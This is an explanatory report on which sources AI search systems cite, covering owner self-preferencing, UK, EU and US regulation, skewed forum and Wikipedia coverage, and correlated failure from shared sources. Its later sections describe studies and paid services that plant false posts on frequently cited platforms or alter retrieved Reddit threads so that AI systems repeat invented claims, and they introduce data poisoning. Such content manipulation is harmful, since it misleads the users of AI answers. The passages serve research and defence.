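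A high ratio doesn't prove that a company instructed its AI to prefer its own sites. Baidu's result comes mostly from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations and none from any other system. Baidu's remaining sites received 4.4% of Wenxin's citations, against a baseline of 1.8%. The same harsh correction would raise that baseline to about 5%, so Wenxin may not favour those sites. Alibaba's Qwen cited Baidu more than any other site, with 10.1% of its citations.

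An AI system may cite its owner's platform more than rival systems do without deliberate favoritism. The owner can index its own platform completely and immediately, while rivals may face blocks or see only part of it. The owner may also have more relevant pages. Doubao's most cited source was ByteDance's Toutiao, which carries an enormous number of Chinese news articles. But other systems should also cite a platform with many good pages, so the number of pages can't explain the whole gap unless those systems have trouble reaching them.

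An AI system may also favor its owner's products because its owner's search engine does. In 2019 the Chinese journalist Fang Kecheng complained that more than half of the first page of Baidu's search results often led to Baidu's own products, especially Baijiahao. If Wenxin retrieves pages through Baidu's search, it could repeat that pattern even if the model itself has no bias toward Baidu's products.

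Researchers could test these explanations by publishing equally good pages on the owner's platform and on a competitor's, confirming that the AI system can reach both, and seeing which it cites. The result would help determine who is to blame, but better access may still harm competition. If Wenxin cites Baijiahao because Baidu blocks other companies from Baijiahao, Wenxin's ranking may be fair, but its rivals still lack the pages.

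The pattern is less consistent among Western systems. In Liu and colleagues' sample, Google's AI search and Grok both cited Reddit most, although Google owns YouTube and Grok's owner has X. YouTube leads the Ahrefs ranking for Google's AI Overviews, but it was also Perplexity's most cited site, with 3.7% of citations, and Perplexity has no platform of its own. Google may therefore cite YouTube often because few other sites have comparably useful videos.

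The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) concluded that Google's ordinary search results favour several of Google's own services, including shopping comparison and flight search, over competing ones. This breaks the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million and that the finding does not include AI Overviews.

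### Google's hold over sites that need visitors

Google also has power over sites it doesn't own. Its main search crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews, so a site can't block one use without also blocking the other.

Google offered narrower controls. Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt, lets a site refuse training and retrieval for Gemini and other products outside search, but it didn't cover AI Overviews. A site could stay out of AI Overviews by barring Google from showing any of its text, but its ordinary search listing would then lose its description too. In 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's case against Google that the search division could train AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training.

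All this weakens the position of sites, including Reddit, when they negotiate licences with Google. But sites lose little by blocking rival developers' crawlers, and can then charge those developers for access.

### The British opt-out

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in changing this. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set conduct rules for the company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on 3 June, requires Google to let sites withhold their pages from its AI features without penalty in ordinary search results. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so the rule covers Reddit and small repair forums as well as newspapers. As with robots.txt, though, the site makes this choice rather than the person who wrote the post.

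The requirement covers retrieval for AI answers and training, including fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular task. Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell sites how often people see and click on their pages in AI answers. Most of these requirements took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI answers but leave its recipes in.

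Google began testing a site-wide opt-out switch on the day of the UK decision. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google planned to extend the controls worldwide, although the UK rule applies only to answers shown to users in the UK.

Google objected to parts of the plan. It said page-level controls would require it to recrawl pages repeatedly and would make AI answers inconsistent. It also warned of free-riding, in which sites would allow retrieval to attract visitors but refuse the training that makes AI answers possible. The CMA had seen no evidence that page-level controls would need more crawling, and Google later said it could introduce them within nine months.

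Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does. They could then block the AI crawler themselves, without trusting Google to follow their instructions. The CMA agreed that this could work but judged it more expensive. Google already has several crawlers, but Googlebot alone made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, and a second crawler on that scale would add costs for Google and the sites it visits.

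The opt-out doesn't require Google to remove a site's text from models already trained on it. Google can't get around a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, but it may still use open datasets that contain the same pages. Google also doesn't have to pay publishers. The CMA expects publishers to get better deals because they can now refuse, and says it will consider further measures if they don't.

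It is less clear whether sites can opt out without hurting themselves. A site that opts out gets no visitors from Google's AI features, including AI Overviews, which has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). If its competitors stay in, Google can answer the same question from their pages, so the site would lose its link in the answer without readers gaining any new reason to visit it. The opt-out is probably most useful to sites whose text is hard to replace and to groups of similar sites that opt out together.

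The requirement removes an advantage Google had over rival developers but gives those rivals no new data. OpenAI pays for Reddit's posts, while Google could use any page in its search index in AI Overviews without asking. A site can now sell its pages to OpenAI and withhold them from Google's AI. Google complained that the rules could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA responded that it is concerned with Google's power in search, which those rivals don't have.

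### Penske Media v. Google

American publishers tried to get a similar result from the courts. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and Chegg, an education company, filed separate antitrust suits against Google. They argued that Google used its search monopoly to get their content for AI answers without paying, because they had to supply that content to appear in search results. Google replied that AI Overviews make search more useful and send visitors to a wider range of sites.

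Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the companies' claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Two years earlier, he had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also recognised the harm to publishers (Montti, 2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*). But the companies had described only an "expectation" of how Google would use their pages, not an agreement (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

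The publishers plausibly argued that a site with no realistic alternative doesn't freely agree to the terms it accepts. But US antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist choose the terms on which it deals with others, and a plaintiff has to show that particular conduct was illegal. In Britain, the CMA can regulate Google's conduct without proving that the company broke the law.

### The European investigation

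In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The investigation also covers Google-owned YouTube, which requires creators to let Google use their videos, including for AI training, but bars rival developers from training on them. Google said the case risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever.

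Google's new opt-out may weaken the part of the case about publishers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that in July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. The merger could make it harder for a site to refuse one and stay in the other.

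On 29 October, five French organisations of publishers and digital businesses sent the Commission a further complaint, with evidence collected since Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. They say that Google's features replace visits to their sites and that they have no effective control over these features. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, they haven't published the complaint, and their statement gives no traffic figures. So outsiders can't yet judge how strong the new evidence is. In August, a French press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for its AI answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*.

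The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or order it to change its conduct. The YouTube part of the case could matter most to rival developers. If the Commission made Google offer them YouTube videos on the same terms as Gemini, they would gain a huge source of speech and video that they can't now lawfully download at scale. The Commission might instead tell Google to let creators refuse to let their videos be used for training. That would reduce Google's advantage and be easier to reconcile with creators' rights, but it wouldn't give rivals access to any videos.

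### Search data for rival developers

Other remedies would help rivals find pages and understand what people search for. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified at the 2025 remedies hearings in the US search case that OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and Google declined. ChatGPT appears to have received some of those results anyway, through suppliers that scrape Google.

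In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. These competitors would receive a one-time copy of part of the index, with the addresses of pages and facts such as when Google last crawled them, and some data on how people use search. Google must also sell them search results for five years. Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he didn't order an AI opt-out for publishers.

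These orders could save the developer of a new search engine a great deal of work. The developer could use the list of addresses to decide what to crawl, and the purchased results to answer questions while it built its own index. It would also have a lawful alternative to buying results from scrapers. Google said the data sharing threatened its users' privacy. It appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing until the appeal was over.

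Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to start sharing search data in January 2027 and to open its Android phone software to rival AI services. Users are due to benefit from July 2027. The Digital Markets Act entitles competing search engines to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. This data can help a rival learn, for example, which of two forum threads about a repair people found more useful.

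Britain is also considering a screen where users would choose their search service. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposal would let AI assistants compete for places on it. The CMA was still analysing responses in late October. A choice screen could bring a rival more users, whose questions would help it improve, but it wouldn't give the rival content from other sites.

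None of the search-data remedies gives developers the right to train on the pages themselves. A start-up could find a Reddit thread's address in Google's index and see from the click data that people value the thread, but Reddit could still block the start-up's crawler. Similarly, Google must share its search data but still decides who may use the videos on YouTube.

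## Whose knowledge AI systems repeat

Even a developer with lawful access to every platform would have only what users chose to write. A source has skewed coverage when its contents or contributors systematically fail to represent what its readers need to know. A forum whose posts are all accurate can still mislead someone who reads every one, because the people with nothing to report never posted.

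### How accurate posts can mislead

Suppose 1,000 people own the same model of dishwasher, and 100 of them have had a fault with it. Thirty of those 100 post about the fault on a forum. The other 900 have less reason to write, and only 18 of them (2%) post that the machine works well. The forum then has 48 posts, and 30 of them (62.5%) describe a fault, although 10% of owners had one.

If p is the true share of owners with a fault, a is the chance that such an owner posts, and b is the chance that a satisfied owner posts, the expected share of posts about faults is

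p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Collecting more posts doesn't help. With 100,000 owners and the same posting habits, the result is still 62.5%. The result would match the true 10% only if both groups were equally likely to post.

Votes can make this worse. A story about a flooded kitchen is more interesting than "no problems so far", so the ten most upvoted posts may all be about faults. A chatbot that retrieves them might answer that owners often report faults. The posts and the answer are all true, but a buyer would badly overestimate the risk.

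The same ten posts may be ideal for someone whose machine has just stopped filling. The forum is a skewed source for judging whether the model is reliable, but much less so for learning how to fix it. Similarly, if a medicine keeps some people awake, a patient deciding whether to take it needs to know how often that happens, which a clinical trial can estimate by following every participant. Once the medicine is keeping the patient awake, they may learn more from others with the same problem.

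### Who writes on Reddit and Wikipedia

In the first half of 2025, 26% of American adults said they used Reddit, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 people (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). About 40% of college graduates used it, compared with 28% of people with some college and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Roughly a third of American adults have a degree, so graduates probably make up about half of Reddit's American adult users. Adults under 30 were especially likely to use the site. Men used it more than women, and Democrats more than Republicans.

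The survey counts all Reddit users, and the people who write the posts may differ even more from the general public. It does not cover users in other countries.

The political makeup of a platform's users can change quickly. In 2025, Gottfried and Park found that 24% of Republicans used X, up from 20% two years earlier, and 19% of Democrats did, down from 26%. A developer that trained a model on X posts from 2023 and retrieves new ones today may therefore be drawing on two politically different groups.

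Wikipedia has a much smaller group of writers. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that just over 600,000 registered users had made an edit in the previous 30 days. In the Wikimedia Foundation's 2024 survey, 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and some chose more than one answer. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports these figures and adds that 3% of American editors were Black and 3.2% Hispanic, compared with 14.2% and 19.5% of the population. Wiki Education recruits students to edit Wikipedia, so it has an interest in drawing attention to these gaps, but the Foundation conducted the survey.

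In a 2011 survey that Price (2011) summarises in *Now Available*, 53% of Wikipedia editors were under 30 and 61% had a university degree. By 2018, most were graduates aged 30 or over, according to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025). Some of the young editors of 2011 may have stayed and grown older. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, still describes Wikipedia's editors as young.

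Nearly half of English Wikipedia's editors are in the United States, and nearly 75% are in five countries that were once part of the British Empire, according to Denny Gallery's *Mapping Wikipedia*. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* dates a similar figure to 2015, so the balance may have shifted since. In 2019, Germany, France and four other rich EU countries supplied only 8.4% of the edition's very active editors, according to The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The Spanish edition drew its editors more widely, although Spain and Argentina supplied slightly over half.

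These surveys depend on who chooses to answer. When researchers corrected a 2008 survey for this, the estimated share of women among American editors rose from 17.8% to 22.7%. Bayer (2024), in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, calls the higher number one of the best estimates available. Of the 100,332 people who started the newer survey, only 10,576 finished it. The answers leaned left of centre, with a substantial group at the far right, but they came from readers as well as editors, and Bayer didn't weight them.

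The size of the gender gap is therefore uncertain, but *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that later studies with better sampling all still found that most editors are men. The Foundation sent out its next survey in April 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Community Insights 2026*.

It is harder to show how much the editors' backgrounds affect the articles. Women are the subjects of 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies, up from less than 16% a decade earlier. Male editors may prefer to write about men, but editors also need published sources, and for centuries historians and newspapers wrote far less about women than about men. *Filling in the Blanks?* found that topics popular with young, educated Western men dominate Wikidata, but did not determine whether the editors' demographics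 were the cause.

### What votes and moderators select

Voting adds another skew because people tend to follow earlier votes. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a single upvote. This made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote them and raised their final ratings by 25% on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, the increase came from the early upvote rather than from better quality. A developer that uses votes as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did when it chose web pages for GPT-2, will therefore select some content because it happened to receive early votes.

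Moderators choose which posts to keep according to their forum's rules. One health forum may delete personal stories because they could mislead patients, while another may consist mostly of them. A chatbot that retrieves from both won't necessarily account for the difference.

Wikipedia forbids original research, so an editor who has repaired a hundred dishwashers can't add what they learned unless somebody has published it. The policy keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it limits the encyclopedia to what publishers choose to cover. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) report in *What did Elon change?* that 40 of the 100 sites that English Wikipedia cites most are mainstream news outlets and only two are academic sources.

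Editors also decide which articles to delete. In April 2017, 41% of the biographies they nominated for deletion on English Wikipedia were about women, compared with only 17% of all biographies on the site. Editors may have held women to a higher standard. But volunteers were also writing many new biographies of women at the time, and new articles are probably more likely to be nominated. Comparing articles of the same age and quality would help separate the two explanations.

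### Languages with little text

Wikipedia has articles in 342 languages, but its readers and editors are concentrated in English. The English edition has about 7 million of the 66 million articles, or 11%, yet it has received 49% of page views since 2015 and has 45% of the active editors.

The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition can be a poor guide to how much people have written in that language. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest edition, with about 6 million articles but few active users. A program called Lsjbot created many of the articles. Seets and colleagues point out that Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its Wikipedia ranks 25th in page views. Chinese ranks eighth, partly because mainland China has blocked Wikipedia since 2019.

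An AI system can partly make up for thin coverage in Hindi by answering a Hindi question from English pages. The answer is in Hindi, but its facts and examples come from people who were mostly writing for readers elsewhere. This may not matter for the boiling point of water, but it matters more for questions about school admissions, local law or which medicines a pharmacy stocks.

Żatuchin found only a weak relationship between the language of a question and the kind of source the AI systems cited: 0.036 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1. This is weak evidence that the languages receive equal coverage, because the sorting software put 77% of the links into a single category, "other web". Also, the audit covered European languages, most of which have far more text online than Pashto or Swahili.

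### Machine-translated Reddit threads

Reddit translates many of its threads by machine and publishes each translation at its own URL. In *Translated Reddit Is Winning AI Citations*, Yesilyurt used these URLs to count how often AI systems cited a translation instead of the original. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking AI citations. The sample contained 64.77 million citations of Reddit from 20 countries between 1 March and 10 June 2026. About 3.7 million, or 5.7%, led to translated pages.

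The share stayed below 1% in English-speaking countries but was much higher elsewhere, especially in Google's products.

| Country | Google AI Overviews | Google AI Mode | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 73.0% | 59.3% | 12.4% |
| Poland | 71.7% | 54.9% | 9.0% |
| Brazil | 57.2% | 47.8% | 17.6% |
| Germany | 52.2% | 40.7% | 7.3% |

These are shares of Reddit citations only. If Reddit received 5% of all AI Overviews citations in Germany, translated threads would account for about 2.6% of the total.

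In Germany, the largest group of translated citations (16.9%) was about daily life there. When someone asked which German supermarket had the best prices, Google cited an English-language thread in which foreigners living in Germany compared the chains, and showed it in machine-translated German. These foreigners are a small and unusual group of shoppers, though they may well have known the prices. A reader who sees fluent German could easily mistake them for locals.

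Yesilyurt also found that one recommendation thread could appear as a source in tens of thousands of answers within four months. A few people's experience with a backpack can therefore reach buyers in many countries, including some where it isn't sold.

Data from other companies support the finding but suggest that it is already out of date. GSQI's *Reddit’s AI Translations Finally Drop Heavily In Google And AI Search*, a search consultant's analysis, uses charts from Semrush, Ahrefs and Sistrix that show translated Reddit pages were prominent in Italy, Spain and Germany. Their visibility fell sharply after Google changed its ranking systems in May and June 2026, though the article gives no percentages. In Yesilyurt's data, the translated share in Google's products held up until 10 June, so most of the fall may have come later. Google may also have cited fewer Reddit threads of every kind,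 which would leave the translated share unchanged.

Translated pages had already fallen from 6.14% of ChatGPT's Reddit citations in April to 0.66% in May, and the drop happened in every country at once. This suggests a change at OpenAI or one of its search suppliers, because users' questions are unlikely to have changed everywhere in the same month.

### Whose opinions models express

A model can also absorb its sources' opinions during training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to about 1,500 Pew opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models that OpenAI had also tuned with human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people.

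The result makes it hard to attribute the models' views to the platforms alone. Reddit's users are unusually well educated, and so were the people whose views the tuned models matched, but the models moved towards those views after they had been trained on most of the web text. The people who rated answers during tuning, and the instructions they followed, probably had more influence.

Another 2023 study, by Durmus and colleagues, compared a model's answers with polls from many countries. The answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the views of people who speak it, so a chatbot can write good Turkish and still give a typically American opinion.

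Newer models also seem politically slanted, at least to their users. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The respondents thought most models leaned left, but saw less of a slant when the researchers had told a model to be neutral. A single instruction can therefore change the opinions users see without changing the model's training text.

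The sources that AI search engines cite can also lean politically. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI engines with Google and Bing and looked up the cited news sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for political bias and credibility. Gemini often cited sites rated far left, and Grok's citations were the least politically neutral. As a group, the AI engines' sources were no more credible or neutral than those of ordinary search. The ratings cover only news sites, so they don't capture the politics of a Reddit thread. An engine can also cite a partisan newspaper for a football score or to dispute its claims.

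### Health answers and YouTube

A skewed source could do the most harm in health. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, had analyzed more than 50,000 health searches in Germany. It found that Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, including those of hospitals, medical reference works and government health portals.

YouTube accounted for only about 4.4% of the citations, however. Google replied that hospitals and doctors publish on YouTube, and that medical channels had made nearly all of the 25 most cited videos. But those 25 were a tiny part of all the videos cited, so they don't show who made the rest.

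The dispute shows that a platform's name reveals little about who made its content. A cardiologist's lecture and a supplement seller's advice both count as YouTube. A better audit would record who made each video and have doctors judge whether the AI answer was correct and whether it left out anything a patient needed. Companies more often count sites, probably because it is much cheaper.

### The case for forums and volunteer encyclopedias

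Every alternative to these platforms is skewed too. The dishwasher's manufacturer knows how many machines have failed under warranty but has little reason to publish the number. Its product page is skewed towards good news and the forum towards faults. A chatbot that uses both can at least report that they conflict, though it would need warranty records or a survey of owners to find the true failure rate of 10%.

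Peec AI says Reddit does well in AI search because it differs from marketing. Reddit was the most cited domain in an analysis of 30 million sources from March 2026, and Peec AI also found that Grok ran a search limited to Reddit in 10.5% of chats. Peec AI's customers want to know where to promote themselves, and the more of them follow these findings to Reddit, the less Reddit will differ from marketing. Peec AI advises them to take part only authentically.

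Forums also hold first-hand experience that is hard to replace, such as what it's like to live with a rare illness. Patients often mention things beyond what doctors consider important enough to measure. Self-selection makes forums unreliable for estimating how common a problem is, but it helps with questions like these because it brings together people who have had the problem.

Other users can correct a mistake within minutes. After the London bombings of July 2005, editors changed Wikipedia's article about them 2,857 times in 24 hours. Many people were working on the page, though not every edit necessarily improved it. Correction can take much longer on obscure subjects. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes a hoax article about an Aboriginal god that stayed on the site for nine years. The fewest people are therefore checking the niche subjects for which a platform is hardest to replace.

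Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, roughly shows what an AI system does without those volunteers. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles and matched them with articles from English Wikipedia. Sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited social networks and other user-generated sites more often. Its nine most cited sites of this kind received 2.8% of all its citations, while Wikipedia's five most cited received 1.5%.

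Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list of good sources is a little unfair, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise. But Wikipedia also came out ahead when the two researchers used reliability scores that combine outside experts' ratings. Higher-rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Volunteer editors appear to contribute judgement about which sources to leave out, as well as free text.

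### Influence without citation

Much of the evidence above comes from counting links, but a link doesn't prove that the source shaped the answer. Żatuchin notes that an AI system can write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a citation afterwards.

A source can also shape text that doesn't cite it, as Wikipedia does with Grokipedia. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, and the text of those articles is on average 90% similar to Wikipedia's by the researchers' measure. Some articles without the notice also copy whole passages. The entry on an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Counting citations would miss most of this reliance, because only 445 of Grokipedia's citations, about one in 100,000, point to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

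When a model answers from retrieved pages, researchers can test directly whether a source influences the answer. They could give the model the same question and the same pages several times, then replace only the Reddit thread with one in which most owners are satisfied and see whether the answer changes.

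## How one source can cause failures in many AI systems

When several chatbots answer from the same forum thread, a mistake in that thread can make all of them wrong at once. A single point of failure is a component whose corruption or loss disrupts every system that relies on it. Correlated failure means systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Both differ from average unreliability, which is how often a typical system is wrong. A source can have very few errors and still be a single point of failure.

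### Five assistants and one source

Suppose five AI assistants each answer a question from a source that is corrupt 5% of the time, and an assistant is wrong whenever its source is corrupt. If each assistant has its own source, and the sources fail independently, the chance that all five are wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same source, they are all wrong 5% of the time. The expected number of wrong assistants is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in both cases.

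| | Five separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong assistants | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 22.6% | 5% |
| Chance that at least three are wrong | 0.12% | 5% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 0.00003% | 5% |

Somebody who uses only one assistant gets a wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the five assistants share a source or not. A shared source even makes it more likely that all five are right (95% of the time, compared with 77% for separate sources). But with separate sources, a person who doubts an answer can check it against the other assistants, and the majority of the five is wrong only about once in 860 questions. With a shared source, the other four repeat the mistake. An audit that tests assistants one at a time and reports their average accuracy wouldn't reveal whether they share a source.

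Real assistants share only some of their sources. If the five relied on the same page for 10% of questions and on separate pages for the rest, they would all be wrong on about 0.5% of questions (0.1 × 0.05), roughly 16,000 times as often as with fully separate sources. Nearly all of these joint failures would come from the questions where they shared a page. A platform with a modest citation share could therefore cause most of the failures that affect every assistant at once.

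### How much AI systems share

Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each of their ten AI search systems cited most. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. Pairs of systems averaged 0.20, or about seven shared sites. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten, while Chinese and English-language systems had much less in common. Reddit's 572 citations came from only four of the systems. A serious failure at Reddit could therefore mislead both Google and Grok but would have little effect on the Chinese systems.

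Two systems can also cite the same site without using the same page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) looked at individual pages. They studied three open deep-research agents, which are AI systems that split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. They gave the three systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. For each system, they listed the pages on user-generated platforms that came up for at least two questions on the same topic. Of the 181 pages listed for STORM or Co-STORM, two of the systems, 37 were on both lists.

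All three systems searched through the same Google service, which probably explains much of the overlap. The search engine is also a shared component, so an error in its ranking could cause errors even in systems that don't favour any particular website.

Commercial products differ widely in how often they cite user-generated platforms. Google's Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1% of its citations to such platforms, and 19 citations went to a single YouTube video about cancelling an internet service. OpenAI's equivalent gave them three of its 748 citations. A false post that caused errors in Gemini's reports might therefore not affect OpenAI's, although the citations don't show everything that either system read.

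### Planted posts in AI search

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of manipulation. They tested whether an ordinary person with no access to an AI company's systems could get false material into AI answers by posting it on sites those systems often cite. In April 2026 they wrote articles containing invented names and figures, after checking that the AI systems had no existing information about them. If one of these details later appeared in an answer, it almost certainly came from the planted articles.

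The first experiment covered three subjects: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers published an article on each subject on YouTube, Medium and seven Chinese platforms. They questioned all ten AI systems every day for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its invented details.

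The next table counts answers only from the day a system first cited an article on the subject, so its percentages are higher.

| Subject | Systems that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The systems also differed widely. Once Grok found the invented concept, it cited a planted article in 30 of 32 answers and repeated invented details in 17. ChatGPT cited a planted article in 7 of 20 answers and repeated invented details in 2. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated the details, and DeepSeek didn't cite them at all.

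A second experiment used ten more fictional subjects, including a toy, a snack shop and a photography project, with three posts about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one AI system, and 29% of the 2,100 answers repeated an invented detail. The three posts about the photography project led eight systems from different companies to repeat the same fiction, which is an example of correlated failure.

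The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons about little-known travel destinations, the article on a frequently cited platform reached an AI answer first. On rarely cited platforms, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted website failed to reach an AI answer within a week. This supports the concern about concentration, because when a system keeps using the same sites, a manipulator can learn where to post.

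An invented subject is the easiest case, however, because a search can find only the planted pages. The question about programmers is closer to what users normally ask, since many people had already discussed it, and invented details appeared in only 3 of 85 answers. The study is therefore strong evidence that a few posts can supply an answer when there are no other sources, but much weaker evidence that they can override a well-documented fact. Other sources are often missing on the subjects where forums are hardest to replace, such as a fault that affects one dishwasher model after a software update.

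The study has other limits. It avoided health, finance and politics, and didn't test whether readers believed the answers. Its rates come from a single period and could change with any product update. The nine platforms did not include Reddit or Wikipedia. In a separate check of how easily new accounts could post, the researchers rated Reddit among the harder sites, because its communities require a record of well-received contributions and readily delete posts. They reported their findings to all ten AI companies, and six acknowledged them.

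Zhang and colleagues examined Reddit more closely, but they simulated false posts by altering search results before they reached the three open systems. Adding one short sentence to a single result made the systems recommend an invented product or service in 22% to 37% of their reports. When the systems received whole Reddit threads, the added text was less than 4% of what they read, but they repeated it in 30% to 53% of the cases where the altered thread came up. In a test with 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

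These figures assume that moderators never remove the false text. The three systems also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to repeat the false text. The researchers couldn't test the commercial products without putting false information on the live web.

### Paid posting and Reddit's response

Companies already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms offering to raise a client's visibility in AI answers. Starting prices for English-language services ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. For $14, they hired a vendor to publicise an invented research technique. The vendor delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later ByteDance's Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This single purchase confirms that a client can pay to get false claims into an AI answer, but it can't show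 how often such services work.

Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental treatments, say that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy have been posting there covertly to get into chatbots' answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved the discussion into weekly threads. This leaves less room for advertising, but also for patients with honest questions.

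Some companies, including Sonos, General Motors and Wayfair, identify themselves when they answer customers on Reddit, according to Axios. Reddit gives companies free tools for doing so. The problem is advertising that readers and AI systems mistake for a customer's opinion.

Reddit says its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour and examines accounts as soon as they are created. Suspicious automated accounts have to prove that a human runs them. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit detected two million inauthentic votes a day, which matters because developers have used votes as a sign of quality. None of these figures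 measure how much Reddit missed.

Reddit's volunteer moderators made more than half of removals in the second half of 2025, but they often act too late to keep posts out of AI search answers. The founder of one marketing agency told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit later took some of them down. Some of the agency's customers also moderate forums on their own niche subjects, so the moderators responsible for removing advertising there may be the advertisers themselves.

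Outsiders have little chance of identifying paid posts. *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* (Vijeh) analysed 51,129 comments from six knife forums. For one brand, 5% of the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with 8% expected by chance. Yet those accounts were 4.5 years old on average and active in many other forums, much like the accounts in a comparison group, so they could belong to paid promoters or to fans of a particular knife.

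### Corrupt training data

A false post that a chatbot retrieves stops causing harm once the chatbot no longer finds it, but deleting the post doesn't help if a model has already trained on it. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training text.

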